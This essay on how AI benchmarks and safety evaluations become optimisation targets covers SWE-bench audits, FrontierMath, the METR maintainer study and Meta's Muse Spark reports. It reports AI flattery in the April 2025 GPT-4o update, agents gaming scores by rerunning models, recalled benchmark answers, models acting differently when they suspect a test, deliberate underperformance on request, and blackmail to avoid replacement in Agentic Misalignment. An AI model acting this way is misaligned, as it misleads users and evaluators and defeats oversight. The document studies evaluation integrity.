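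An evaluator can also keep secret how the scores will be weighted. Truong and colleagues discuss an economic model in which an evaluator announces two possible sets of weights and chooses between them at random. A developer who knows that only mathematics will count has a reason to work only on mathematics, but if either mathematics or programming might count, it is safer to improve both. In the model, choosing at random can work better than any scheme with weights known in advance, if developers dislike risk and know their own strengths better than the evaluator does.

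Even when a test's questions are private, developers can train on the same kind of task if the design is public. If the owner announces that the test consists of multiple-choice questions on medicine, developers can train on thousands of similar questions without seeing any from the test. Keeping the format secret would make this harder, but outsiders could not judge whether the test measures medical knowledge or skill at multiple choice. An evaluator could instead publish the design and keep a second private set of questions in a different format, which would show how much of the gain from this training depends on the format.

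## Why better evaluations and better models advance together

Models eventually score so high on even a private or refreshed test that somebody has to build a harder one. This has happened several times since 2023 in software engineering and mathematics. Evaluations and models may be improving each other, or models may be improving for other reasons, such as more computing power, while the tests only measure the progress. The difference matters to anyone deciding how much to spend on evaluations.

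### How tests and models could help each other

A sensitive test lets a team detect and keep small improvements, and a test that takes little compute lets it try many ideas. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt recalls that computer vision researchers often searched for new network designs on the small images of CIFAR-10 and scaled up only the promising ones to ImageNet. He adds that, according to folklore, some of the best ImageNet designs started this way.

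Tests also influence what researchers work on, both across the field and within companies. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that DARPA's first speech benchmark, in 1987, showed that the leading AI systems could not beat simple statistical methods. In 2012, an eight-layer neural network won on ImageNet by a wide margin, and the field turned to deep learning. At Anthropic, the team behind the coding agent Claude Code at first relied on feedback from users and employees. It then wrote evals for concision and later for over-engineering, which gave researchers something specific to improve.

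Benchmarks can also supply training tasks, or at least a method for making them. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) published *SWE-bench*, a benchmark of software repairs, along with 19,000 training tasks from 37 projects that do not appear in the benchmark.

Better models help improve evaluations in turn. As they approach the top score on old tests, people have a reason to build new ones. Their failures help people find faulty tasks, because a strong model's wrong answer is more likely to come from a flaw in the test. Models can also help build evaluations. *SWE-bench* required a lot of manual effort to collect tasks and set up a working copy of each project. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) notes that researchers have since used software agents for both jobs in the benchmarks SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench.

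### SWE-bench, from 2% to 81%

SWE-bench shows most of these effects. Jimenez and colleagues, at Princeton and the University of Chicago, started with about 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that came with new tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the 2,294 changes that made at least one failing test pass. Each became a task in which a model gets the issue and the code from before the change. The model passes if its own change makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others.

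The best model in October 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks in SWE-bench. It was given files chosen by a search program and did not work as an agent. For almost half of the tasks, a selection of typical length included none of the files that needed editing. When the researchers gave Claude 2 the right files, it solved 4.8%. They worried that such low scores would discourage people, so they also released SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 easier tasks.

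Much of the early progress came from better harnesses. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), GPT-4 scored 2.7% on SWE-bench Lite with an early search-based harness and 28.3% with one called CodeR.

OpenAI also suspected that many tasks were unfair. In one, the model had to fix a program that ignored a setting, but the hidden test required a warning with the exact wording the developers had agreed on in a discussion the model could not see. OpenAI hired 93 software developers to check 1,699 of the tasks, with three people per task, and discarded the 68.3% in which at least one of them found a serious fault. It chose 500 of the remaining tasks to form SWE-bench Verified.

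The same GPT-4o model scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the Verified set, both with the best harness OpenAI tried. Part of the difference is that the Verified tasks are easier on average, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if OpenAI had removed impossible tasks.

| Date | Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | SWE-bench | Claude 2, with retrieved files | 1.96% |
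| August 2024 | SWE-bench | GPT-4o, best harness tried | 16% |
| August 2024 | SWE-bench Verified | GPT-4o, best harness tried | 33.2% |
| About August 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | Best reported | 74.9% |
| February 2026 | SWE-bench Verified | Best reported | 80.9% |
| September 2025 | SWE-bench Pro, public tasks | GPT-5 | 23.3% |
| Eight months later | SWE-bench Pro, public tasks | Best reported | 80.3% |

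So the rise from 1.96% to 33.2% in ten months came from better models, better harnesses and a better test, which alone doubled the score.

### The audit of February 2026

Progress on the Verified set then slowed to six points in six months. To find out why, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in at least 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a detail that the issue did not mention, such as the name of a new function. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the issue did not describe.

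The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model had trouble with, which probably include most of the impossible ones. It comes to 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500. That is still well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI had confidently estimated, partly because three people had checked each task. If the 82 tasks were truly impossible, no model could score above 83.6%, so a score of 80.9% left at most 2.7 points to gain.

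Some models solved tasks that should have been nearly impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them, which added 6.2 points to its score, slightly more than the whole field had gained in six months. In one of these tasks, the hidden tests required a specific parameter, and GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it had recalled the parameter from the release notes of a later version of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task. All three reproduced the original fix or details of the task text for some tasks, which shows that they had seen some of the material. OpenAI did not estimate how much this raised each model's score.

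Olivia Watkins, who works on evaluations at OpenAI, says in Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified* that it is much easier to find a fault by looking at a very capable agent's best attempt than by looking at the task alone. When a sensible repair fails because it gave a function a different name, an engineer can see at once what is wrong with the test. In 2024, models mostly failed because of their own mistakes, so their attempts revealed little about the tests, which would help explain why that year's review missed so many faults. This is probably the best evidence from SWE-bench that better models lead to better evaluations.

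Her colleague Mia Glaese does not think Verified was a mistake. She thinks a benchmark is most useful when models solve about 20% of it or less, because developers then have something to improve. Once models scored near the top, she says, Verified started to measure how well an agent guesses the name of a function. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### SWE-bench Pro

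Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI had already built a successor, *SWE-Bench Pro*, with more room for scores to improve. They predicted in September 2025 that Verified would give developers less and less useful feedback over the next 6 to 12 months. In Verified, 161 of the 500 tasks need a change of only one or two lines, whereas Pro excludes changes of fewer than ten lines. Pro's reference solutions average 107 lines across four files.

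The team also tried to fix the known faults. It added a list of requirements to each task and stated any particular names the tests expected. To reduce contamination, it used projects whose licences discourage companies from training on the code, and private code from start-ups. Of the 1,865 tasks, 731 are public and 858 form a held-out set for detecting overfitting later. GPT-5 came first on the public tasks with 23.3%, and no model scored above 17.8% on the private start-up code.

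OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026. The next day, a LessWrong post called *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 random tasks, carried out with Claude's help. The most common problem was that the tests were too lenient. One task was to add a way to register on a website without an email address, but every test supplied one. Another task came from a version of the code with a bug that made the "is not one of" operator behave like "is one of", and the tests required the bug. The audit also found that the new lists of requirements often went far beyond what the tests checked.

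The best score on Pro's public tasks rose to 80.3% within eight months. OpenAI then audited Pro too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, while human engineers judged 249 tasks to be broken. OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of Pro. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro because some models copied solutions from the stored history of the code.

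The best model's score of 80.3% means it passed 587 tasks, but the agents judged only 531 tasks sound, and the engineers only 482. It must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the agents' count, or 105 by the engineers'. On those tasks, the tests may have accepted incomplete work, or the model may have guessed what the tests checked for or already known the answer. The scores at the start and end of the rise may also come from different harnesses. Models very likely got better at this kind of work in those eight months, but the 57-point rise is a poor measure of how much.

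The audit also shows that models help least with finding lenient tests. The human engineers named these as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in only 4.1%. Lenient tests pass bad work, so they are harder to notice than tests that reject good work, which produce suspicious failures an auditor can investigate. Auditors who start from failures will tend to correct the faults that lower scores and overlook those that raise them.

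### FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems. When it launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5%. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on this version in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

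Removing problems explains very little of that rise. A score of 5% on 50 problems is two or three correct answers, which would be 5% to 7% of 43 problems. Corrected answer keys could matter more, because early models may have lost points for correct answers. Only rerunning the 2025 models on the corrected set would show how many points they lost.

Tier 4 is weaker evidence than SWE-bench that a test can cause progress. It has only a few dozen problems, far too few to train on, and no change of harness is known to have raised its score tenfold. Developers were working on mathematical reasoning anyway, using many other problems, and Tier 4 may only have measured their progress.

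### Would scores have risen anyway?

One rival explanation is that models have a general capability that lifts all benchmarks at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes scores with a simple formula:

$$\text{score}(m, b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores rise. Epoch AI uses a model of this kind to combine many benchmarks into a single index. Suppose that capability grows by one unit a year and that two benchmarks have $\alpha = 2$:

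| Year | Capability | Score, difficulty 2 | Score, difficulty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12% | 2% |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 12% |
| 3 | 3 | 88% | 50% |
| 4 | 4 | 98% | 88% |

Both benchmarks go from little known to nearly saturated, even though nobody in this example worked on either. A steep rise in scores on one test is therefore not evidence that the test caused any improvement.

Another rival explanation is that designers choose tasks that models are about to master. By the formula, a score climbs from 5% to 95% as capability grows by $5.9/\alpha$, and this amount is the same at any difficulty. A designer who sets the difficulty slightly above the best current model will therefore soon see rapid progress. Designers do choose tasks this way, as Erdil of Mechanize recommends. Tests on which every model keeps scoring zero also tend to be forgotten, so the famous benchmarks are mostly those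 on which scores rose. SWE-bench, where scores started at 1.96%, was a bolder choice than most, but even its makers added an easier version.

Epoch AI's analyses of its benchmark data support the idea of a general factor, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even in different subjects. But newer models are trained with more computing power and better data, and any two quantities that both grow over time will correlate. Laboratories also work on dozens of evaluations at once, so targeted effort could produce the same pattern. And if a laboratory uses its evaluations to choose a training recipe that improves everything, the general factor is partly a result of evaluation.

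The variation that the general factor doesn't explain is more informative. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), from Epoch AI, reports a second pattern, in which some models are better at agent tasks than their general level suggests, and worse at vision and mathematics. Anthropic's models show this pattern most strongly, and Anthropic has concentrated on coding and agents. The tenfold difference in GPT-4's scores between harnesses is stronger evidence that targeted work changes scores, because the model's weights stayed the same and general capability cannot account for it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that most of the recent progress at equal compute vanished once every model had the same preparation. This also shows that targeted work changes scores, but not that it made the models more useful.

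Demand could also drive improvements in both evaluations and models. Companies pay for coding agents, so laboratories would work on coding even without SWE-bench, and researchers would build coding tests even if they didn't intend to steer the laboratories. People would then credit the benchmark with progress that demand caused.

To help separate these explanations, an evaluator could collect sealed tasks of a kind that no developer tests, matched to a popular benchmark by starting score. Suppose models start at 20% on both, and a year later they score 70% on the popular benchmark. If they also score near 70% on the sealed tasks, general improvement is enough to explain the rise. If they score 30%, developers focused on tasks that were tested, or on tasks that customers value. To tell those two apart, the sealed tasks would have to be about as valuable to customers as the benchmark tasks.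 Nobody seems to have run this experiment on a large scale, and it is hard to run because outsiders do not know what laboratories test internally.

### From passing tests to accepted work

A partial substitute is to measure a quality that a popular benchmark leaves out. SWE-bench checks whether a patch (a proposed code change) passes the tests, but not whether the code is clear or fits the project's conventions. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers (people who decide which changes a project accepts) from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches written by AI models. They said whether they would accept each patch, without knowing whether it came from a person or a model.

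Such decisions are partly a matter of taste. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. Before this adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 34.9 points below the benchmark score. After it, the gap was still 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have gone into the project.

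Maintainers rejected some patches for style, but others because they broke other code or did not fix the reported problem. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that a score supports a wider claim only with extra assumptions. Anyone who reads 60% on Verified as "solves 60% of real issues" is assuming that the tests can replace a maintainer's review, and METR's result is direct evidence against that assumption.

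The study has limits that mostly put the models at a disadvantage. The models had one attempt, whereas a human contributor gets comments and revises. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems. In the models' favor, the maintainers ignored missing tests, which they would normally ask for. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be different now. METR made a similar comparison earlier with one model, 18 tasks and its own staff as reviewers. Those tasks needed changes of over 500 lines on average, against about 17 here, so the results are not comparable.

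METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked this on 27 issues and found one where the tests had rejected an acceptable patch. OpenAI's audit may have reached a different result because it looked only at tasks that a strong model kept failing, while METR's sample included failures by older models on sound tasks.

The trend is weak evidence at best that qualities a benchmark doesn't measure improve more slowly than those it does. The adjusted acceptance rate grew by 9.6 points a year less than the benchmark score, as one would expect if developers were improving what the benchmark measures. But the standard error is 5.5, and if we count only the models that led at their release, the difference falls to 4.1 with a standard error of 12.1.

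The differences between models are more suggestive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, which SWE-bench does not reward, and GPT-5's code quality was well behind that of Anthropic's models. Anthropic had internal evals for over-engineering, so it may have been tracking code quality, but nobody outside the company can tell whether those evals explain these differences.

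### Three views of what benchmarks do

Shunyu Yao, who co-wrote SWE-bench, thinks building the right evaluations now matters more than finding new training methods. In his essay *The Second Half* (2025), written while he worked at OpenAI, he argues that researchers spent the first half of AI's history inventing methods, which brought more recognition than making benchmarks. This produced a recipe that works almost everywhere: train a large model on text, let it reason, and apply reinforcement learning. He writes that a method designed for one task might raise its score by 5%, while the next general model raises it by 30% without being designed for that task.

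If he is right, general capability explains most of the rise in scores on any one benchmark, and evaluations matter mainly because they determine what the recipe is applied to. He points out that AI has beaten people at chess, Go and many exams without changing the economy much, and he blames two habits of testing. Most benchmarks run without a person taking part, though real work involves one, and they treat tasks as independent, though an engineer who has fixed ten bugs in a project is faster at the eleventh. METR's study supports his first point, since its models had no chance to respond to a reviewer.

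Glaese also wants tests of longer work, design decisions and maintainability, and expects that people will have to do much of the grading, which is expensive. A laboratory can't score hundreds of checkpoints that way, so it would have to let models do the grading, with the faults of learned graders, or use the realistic tests only for occasional checks and keep hill climbing on cheaper ones.

Hardt calls benchmarks the field's engine of progress. He accepts most of the criticisms of them, but argues that anyone who believes AI has progressed must also believe that benchmarks have in some sense worked, because the field has advanced mainly through competition on leaderboards. This argument shows that benchmarks did not prevent progress, but not how much slower progress would have been without them, since there is no comparable field that didn't use them. His evidence that rankings carry over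 between datasets is more useful here, because it means researchers who picked winners by benchmark were picking models that were also better on other datasets. Hardt regards the success of benchmarks as an observation made in hindsight that still lacks a theory.

Bernard Koch and David Peterson, in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), agree that benchmarks worked but examine their drawbacks. Using interviews and an analysis of publications, they trace benchmarking to the American government's intervention in the 1980s, which replaced open-ended exploration with measurable progress on tasks of military and commercial interest. The field could grow quickly because newcomers could use a single number to decide what to work on, and funders could use it to see what they were getting. But relying on that number also discouraged work that would not raise it soon. Koch and Peterson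 think this narrowed research to ever larger deep learning models, while problems such as explaining a model's decisions and limiting its energy use got less attention.

A whole field can get stuck on a local peak in this way, because a new approach usually starts out worse than one that thousands of people have tuned. Deep learning is a counterexample, since neural networks were out of fashion until they won on ImageNet, but they won on accuracy, which the benchmark measured. A slightly less accurate method that was much easier to understand would have lost, and few people would have had a reason to look at it again.

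## Safety evaluations as targets of optimisation

Developers also use scores to judge whether a model is safe. Some safety evaluations test how a model behaves, for example whether it lies under pressure or helps with a cyberattack. Others test dangerous capabilities, such as whether it could break into a network, and a high score on these is a warning. A developer that optimises a model for a behaviour test may get one that behaves well only on the test. Developers may also use a published test of dangerous capabilities to improve those capabilities.

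### The sycophancy update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Telling people what they want to hear is called sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's tests.

OpenAI trains its chat models on a weighted mix of reward signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, and the company did not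 publish an experiment that removed one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs data contributed.

Before the launch, the offline evaluations generally looked good, and the A/B test did too. In an A/B test, a small number of users try the new version and OpenAI compares their reactions with those of other users. But thumbs feedback is one of the measures in these tests, and the update had just made it part of the reward. A user who enjoys flattery gives it a thumbs-up whether the feedback is used for the reward or for the test, so the A/B test could not reveal that the reward favoured flattery.

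Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its rules for model behaviour discourage it and staff had discussed the risk. The company gave more weight to the quantitative results and launched the model. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

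OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. The second change probably matters more, because testers can notice unwanted traits that nobody has written a test for.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

Safety scores can also rise when nobody has worked on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) condensed the scores of dozens of models on ordinary capability benchmarks into one capability score per model. It then measured how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability. Many matched it closely, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions.

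The formula used to score a model's stated confidence can decide the result. Suppose one model gives 70% confidence for every answer and is right 70% of the time, and another gives 90% and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, because their confidence matches their accuracy. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. It is $0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$ for the first model and $0.9 \times 0.1^2 + 0.1 \times 0.9^2 = 0.09$ for the second. The more accurate model scores better even though it is no better calibrated. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score tracked capability closely, while a measure of calibration error alone did not.

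A developer is safetywashing when it presents capability gains as progress on safety. A safety score that tracks capability can still measure something important, since people who ask a model for medical advice are better off if it holds fewer false beliefs. But the developer would probably have made that gain without any safety work. To find out whether safety work had an effect, researchers have to compare the same model before and after the work and check its capabilities separately.

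### Automated researchers that climb on safety benchmarks

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports such comparisons for ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, reward hacking and jailbreaks (disguised harmful requests that a model complies with). The three researchers did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods and tried them on open models with 2 to 7 billion weights. Each attempt used about 30 minutes of training on one chip. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. They could invent methods but could not copy answers from a stronger model.

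The agents climbed on three to five benchmarks per failure. For each benchmark $b$, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

$$\text{closed}_b = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closes 0.9, 0.9 and 0 of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent could not score well while neglecting one benchmark. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly lowered the model's scores on general knowledge, school mathematics or instruction following.

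Each failure also had a held-out benchmark that the agents never saw. For deception, the agents climbed on parts of a benchmark called MASK, and the held-out test was DeceptionBench. For power seeking and privacy, the held-out test was another part of a benchmark they had climbed on, which is a weaker check. The top method beat the untrained model on all ten held-out benchmarks.

The researchers used the held-out scores to choose among the leading methods, so they needed another test that they had not used for any choice. They used Petri, an open-source tool in which one model invents scenarios and questions the tested model over several turns. The chosen methods did better than no training on almost every failure, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents had only one benchmark to optimise, the gains did not generalise.

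For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year of AI safety experience each spent up to eight hours developing methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the human researchers closed 20%.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. Selection also inflates the agents' figure, because it is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours of hill climbing to pass the best human idea, so much of their advantage may come from repeated attempts. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference.

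The capability check was also too small to detect moderate losses. It used 200 prompts from IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points, so every method passed. IFEval scores fell under the best method for each of the ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Any one of these drops could be noise, but ten in the same direction are hard to explain by chance, so the training probably made the models somewhat worse at following instructions.

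The researchers also confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent reran the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours, the checkpoint scored 65% on a Petri audit, close to the released model's 72%. But Petri was the optimisation target in this experiment, so the 65% is a development score and gives less assurance than the earlier Petri results. The method also works only on failures that somebody has already measured. OpenAI could not have used it against sycophancy in April 2025 without first building a sycophancy test.

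### Models that suspect a test

Even a held-out test is misleading if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. For its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026), Meta had a language model read Muse Spark's reasoning during behavioural tests and flag every sample that showed even a vague suspicion of being evaluated. The average rate was 17.6% on public benchmarks and 1.0% on Meta's internal ones. Kili Technology's *What Meta's Muse Spark Report Reveals About LLM Benchmarks* gives the figures as 19.8% and 2.0%, perhaps from another edition of the report.

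| Evaluation | Share of samples with suspicion | Measure | Result with suspicion | Result without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeceptionBench (public) | 35.8% | Deception, from 0 to 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| AbstentionBench (public) | 8.5% | Correctly declined to answer | 82% | 57% |
| CharXiv with missing images (public) | 7.0% | Made up an answer | 14% | 32% |
| IHEval (public) | 6.8% | Followed the right instruction, from 0 to 1 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
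| Underspecified Intent (internal) | 2.2% | Understood what the user wanted | 73% | 71% |

*Selected results from Meta.*

The averages weight each benchmark equally, and two versions of DeceptionBench pull the public average up. Weighting each sample equally gives 9.9% for the public benchmarks and 1.2% for the internal ones, which is still a large gap. Meta suggests that Muse Spark may have been trained on discussions of the public benchmarks, or that the internal scenarios may have looked more realistic.

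Another result in the report supports the realism explanation. On tests of chemical and biological knowledge, several of which are public, the model flagged a possible test in at most 2.1% of samples. A chemistry question looks like something a user might ask, whereas a staged dilemma about lying looks like a test. Meta could better distinguish the explanations by writing new scenarios in the style of DeceptionBench. If the model flagged those just as often, memory of the original could not be the reason.

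A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. Meta found statistically significant differences on three evaluations, and in all three the model did better when it suspected a test. Meta's summary gives the total number of evaluations as 20, but its detailed analysis gives it as ten. Suspicion may not have caused the better results, because an obvious trick question is easier both to recognise as a test and to answer correctly. Even if suspicion caused the whole difference on AbstentionBench, it would have raised the overall score by only about 2 points, because the model voiced it in so few samples.

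That estimate leaves out any suspicion the model did not put into words. When Meta asked directly, Muse Spark identified about 43% of a sample of risk-related tasks as evaluations. When told to do badly on chemical and biological tasks, it scored 32 points lower on them, while its general-knowledge score hardly changed. Meta found no good evidence that the model does this unprompted.

Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, observed more evaluation awareness in Muse Spark than in any model it had tested before. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to hide this awareness better. It notes that a main way to detect the awareness is to read the model's reasoning, which outside evaluators can do only if the developer lets them.

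Evaluation awareness makes it harder to interpret a large gain on a safety benchmark. In April, Meta said it was working to reduce harmful behaviour in Agentic Misalignment, a public test in which an AI agent can avoid being replaced or keep its goal only by doing something harmful, such as blackmail. In July, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) showed that the next version took harmful actions in 1.1% of scenarios, down from 47.7%. Over the same period, the model's score on a set of situational awareness tests, which measure its understanding of its own circumstances, rose from 29.3 to 55.1. The fall in harmful actions could therefore reflect better behaviour, better recognition of the test, or both.

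Some of Meta's other results suggest that behaviour did improve. On one benchmark, the new model wrongly refused 4.8% of harmless requests, down from 8.0%, so it had not simply become more reluctant to answer. Meta judged its reasoning sound in 96 of 98 deliberately unfamiliar scenarios. Under sustained pressure, it still gave way in 21 of 237 scenarios in which two principles conflicted and one clearly should have prevailed. Meta wrote and graded these scenarios itself, so they are weaker evidence than an outside test.

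### Does publishing a dangerous-capability test speed up the capability?

Governments can use a public test of hacking skill as a warning of what models can do, but developers can also train models on it, because a training environment needs only tasks and a grader.

Paul Christiano, who founded the research group from which METR grew, argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that sharing tasks, evaluation methods and results for language model agents reduces risk overall, even if it attracts more investment. One reason is that these agents work through steps written in ordinary language, which people can read and oversee, so he would rather a given level of ability came from them than from larger, opaque models. Another is that neglecting agents now would leave easy improvements for later, when somebody could make them all at once and give society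 little time to adapt. He also thought that better public understanding of what models can do would help people prepare.

His argument about oversight depends on the written steps reliably showing what the agent is doing. Apollo's warning about concealed awareness is a reason to doubt that they do, and so is training that rewards a model for hiding its cheating. The argument about preparation does not depend on the steps being reliable.

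The reasons for withholding apply more to the tasks than to the results. Some tasks contain hazardous information, and any published task can end up in training data. If a behaviour test leaks this way, the model looks safer than it is. A leaked capability test at least errs on the side of caution, because it makes the model look more dangerous than it is. But if developers train on many tasks similar to those in the capability test, the dangerous skill may improve, and then the high score is correct.

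Evaluators can also publish only part of an evaluation. WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, was stripped of sensitive information before its release in 2024. An evaluator can also keep the tasks private and publish the design, as Truong and colleagues propose, along with the results. Governments and the public would then get most of the information that Christiano wants them to have, but outsiders could not check the tasks for faults.

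A developer that pays for a benchmark can have access to tasks that are withheld from the public. In January 2025, Epoch AI explained the terms on which it had built FrontierMath. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to them and their solutions, except for a set of 50 whose solutions Epoch AI would withhold. OpenAI had promised orally not to train on the problems. Epoch AI had agreed not to reveal OpenAI's role until around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, and some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about that role.

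Even if OpenAI kept that promise, it could use the problems to compare checkpoints and see where its models failed, while its competitors could not. Advanced mathematics is not a dangerous capability in itself, but the same terms would be more troubling for a test of hacking or biology. Contributors who want to help the public track AI progress should know whether a developer will also use their work to speed up that progress.

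Tests of automated AI research are the clearest case of a measure used both as a safety warning and as a target for improvement. Meta treats high scores on them as a warning sign, because AI that speeds up its own development could outpace people's ability to evaluate it. Its threshold on MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning contests, is a medal in 60% of attempts, and Muse Spark won one in 15.8%. On the hardest part of SWE-bench Verified, the threshold is about 50%, and Muse Spark scored 42.9%. In the same passage, Meta mentions "ongoing work to achieve fully autonomous software engineering performance", so the company is working towards an ability that it also counts as a warning sign. Similarly, PostTrainBench measures how well agents do post-training, and RSI-Dojo trains them to do it. The agents that Chen and colleagues used to reduce deception could probably raise scores on capability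 benchmarks too, since little in their procedure is specific to safety.

Nobody seems to have measured how much publishing a dangerous-capability test speeds up the capability's development. Trends in test scores don't answer this. Between April and July 2026, Meta's model rose from 65.4% to 92.9% on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, but only from 0.0% to 0.5% on CyScenarioBench, a private one. The difference could come from optimising for the public test, but it could also arise because CyScenarioBench is much harder and a general improvement barely changes a score near zero.

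The indirect evidence is mixed. People have put a lot of work into harnesses for SWE-bench, which shows that a popular public test can attract effort. But large laboratories build many tests of their own, so one more public test may add little to what they already know. A public test probably has a larger effect for smaller developers, who can't afford to build their own, and for skills that nobody else has turned into gradable tasks.

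### Which tests to optimise and which to reserve

A developer that never trained against its safety tests would leave known failures in place, and one that trained against all of them would have no way to check the result. The evidence above suggests a division like this:

| Test | Use | Holder |
|---|---|---|
| Several different benchmarks for a known failure | Optimise, while checking for lost capability and needless refusals | The training team |
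| The same failure in another format or setting | Use occasionally, to choose between finished candidates | A separate team in the company |
| New scenarios, and reviews of the model's reasoning | Check the final model, and never use as a reward | An outside evaluator |
| Dangerous-capability tasks | Measure the most the model can do, and never select for low scores | An outside evaluator or a government institute |

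A developer that selected for low scores on hacking tasks might get a model that refuses or underperforms in tests but still has the skill. For some evaluations, Meta therefore also tests a version of its model without refusal training, which gives a better estimate of what somebody could do with the model after getting around its safeguards.

As with cheating, reviews of the model's reasoning should not affect the reward, or the model may learn to hide its suspicion that it is being tested. When Chen and colleagues trained larger models, they rejected methods that increased evaluation awareness. This carries some of the same risk, because it favours methods that only make the model mention its awareness less. An outside evaluator should therefore also compare the model's behaviour in tests with records of its ordinary use, which can reveal a difference even if the model never mentions being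 tested.

Outside evaluators already do some of this work. Irregular tested Meta's Muse Spark on two of its own private suites and reported the results in *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. An outside holder of the tests is useful only if it is independent of the developer. It should own the tasks, be free to publish bad results without the developer's approval, and have access to the model's reasoning. Some arrangements have not met these conditions. FrontierMath's original terms gave ownership of the tasks to the developer, and OpenAI's staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

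Reserved tests also become less useful over time. If an outside evaluator reports that a model gives in to flattery from someone claiming to be a doctor, the developer will fix that case, and that scenario will no longer be an independent check on the next version. The evaluator can slow this down by describing the type of failure without sharing the scenarios, but it will still need new scenarios for later models and funding to produce them.
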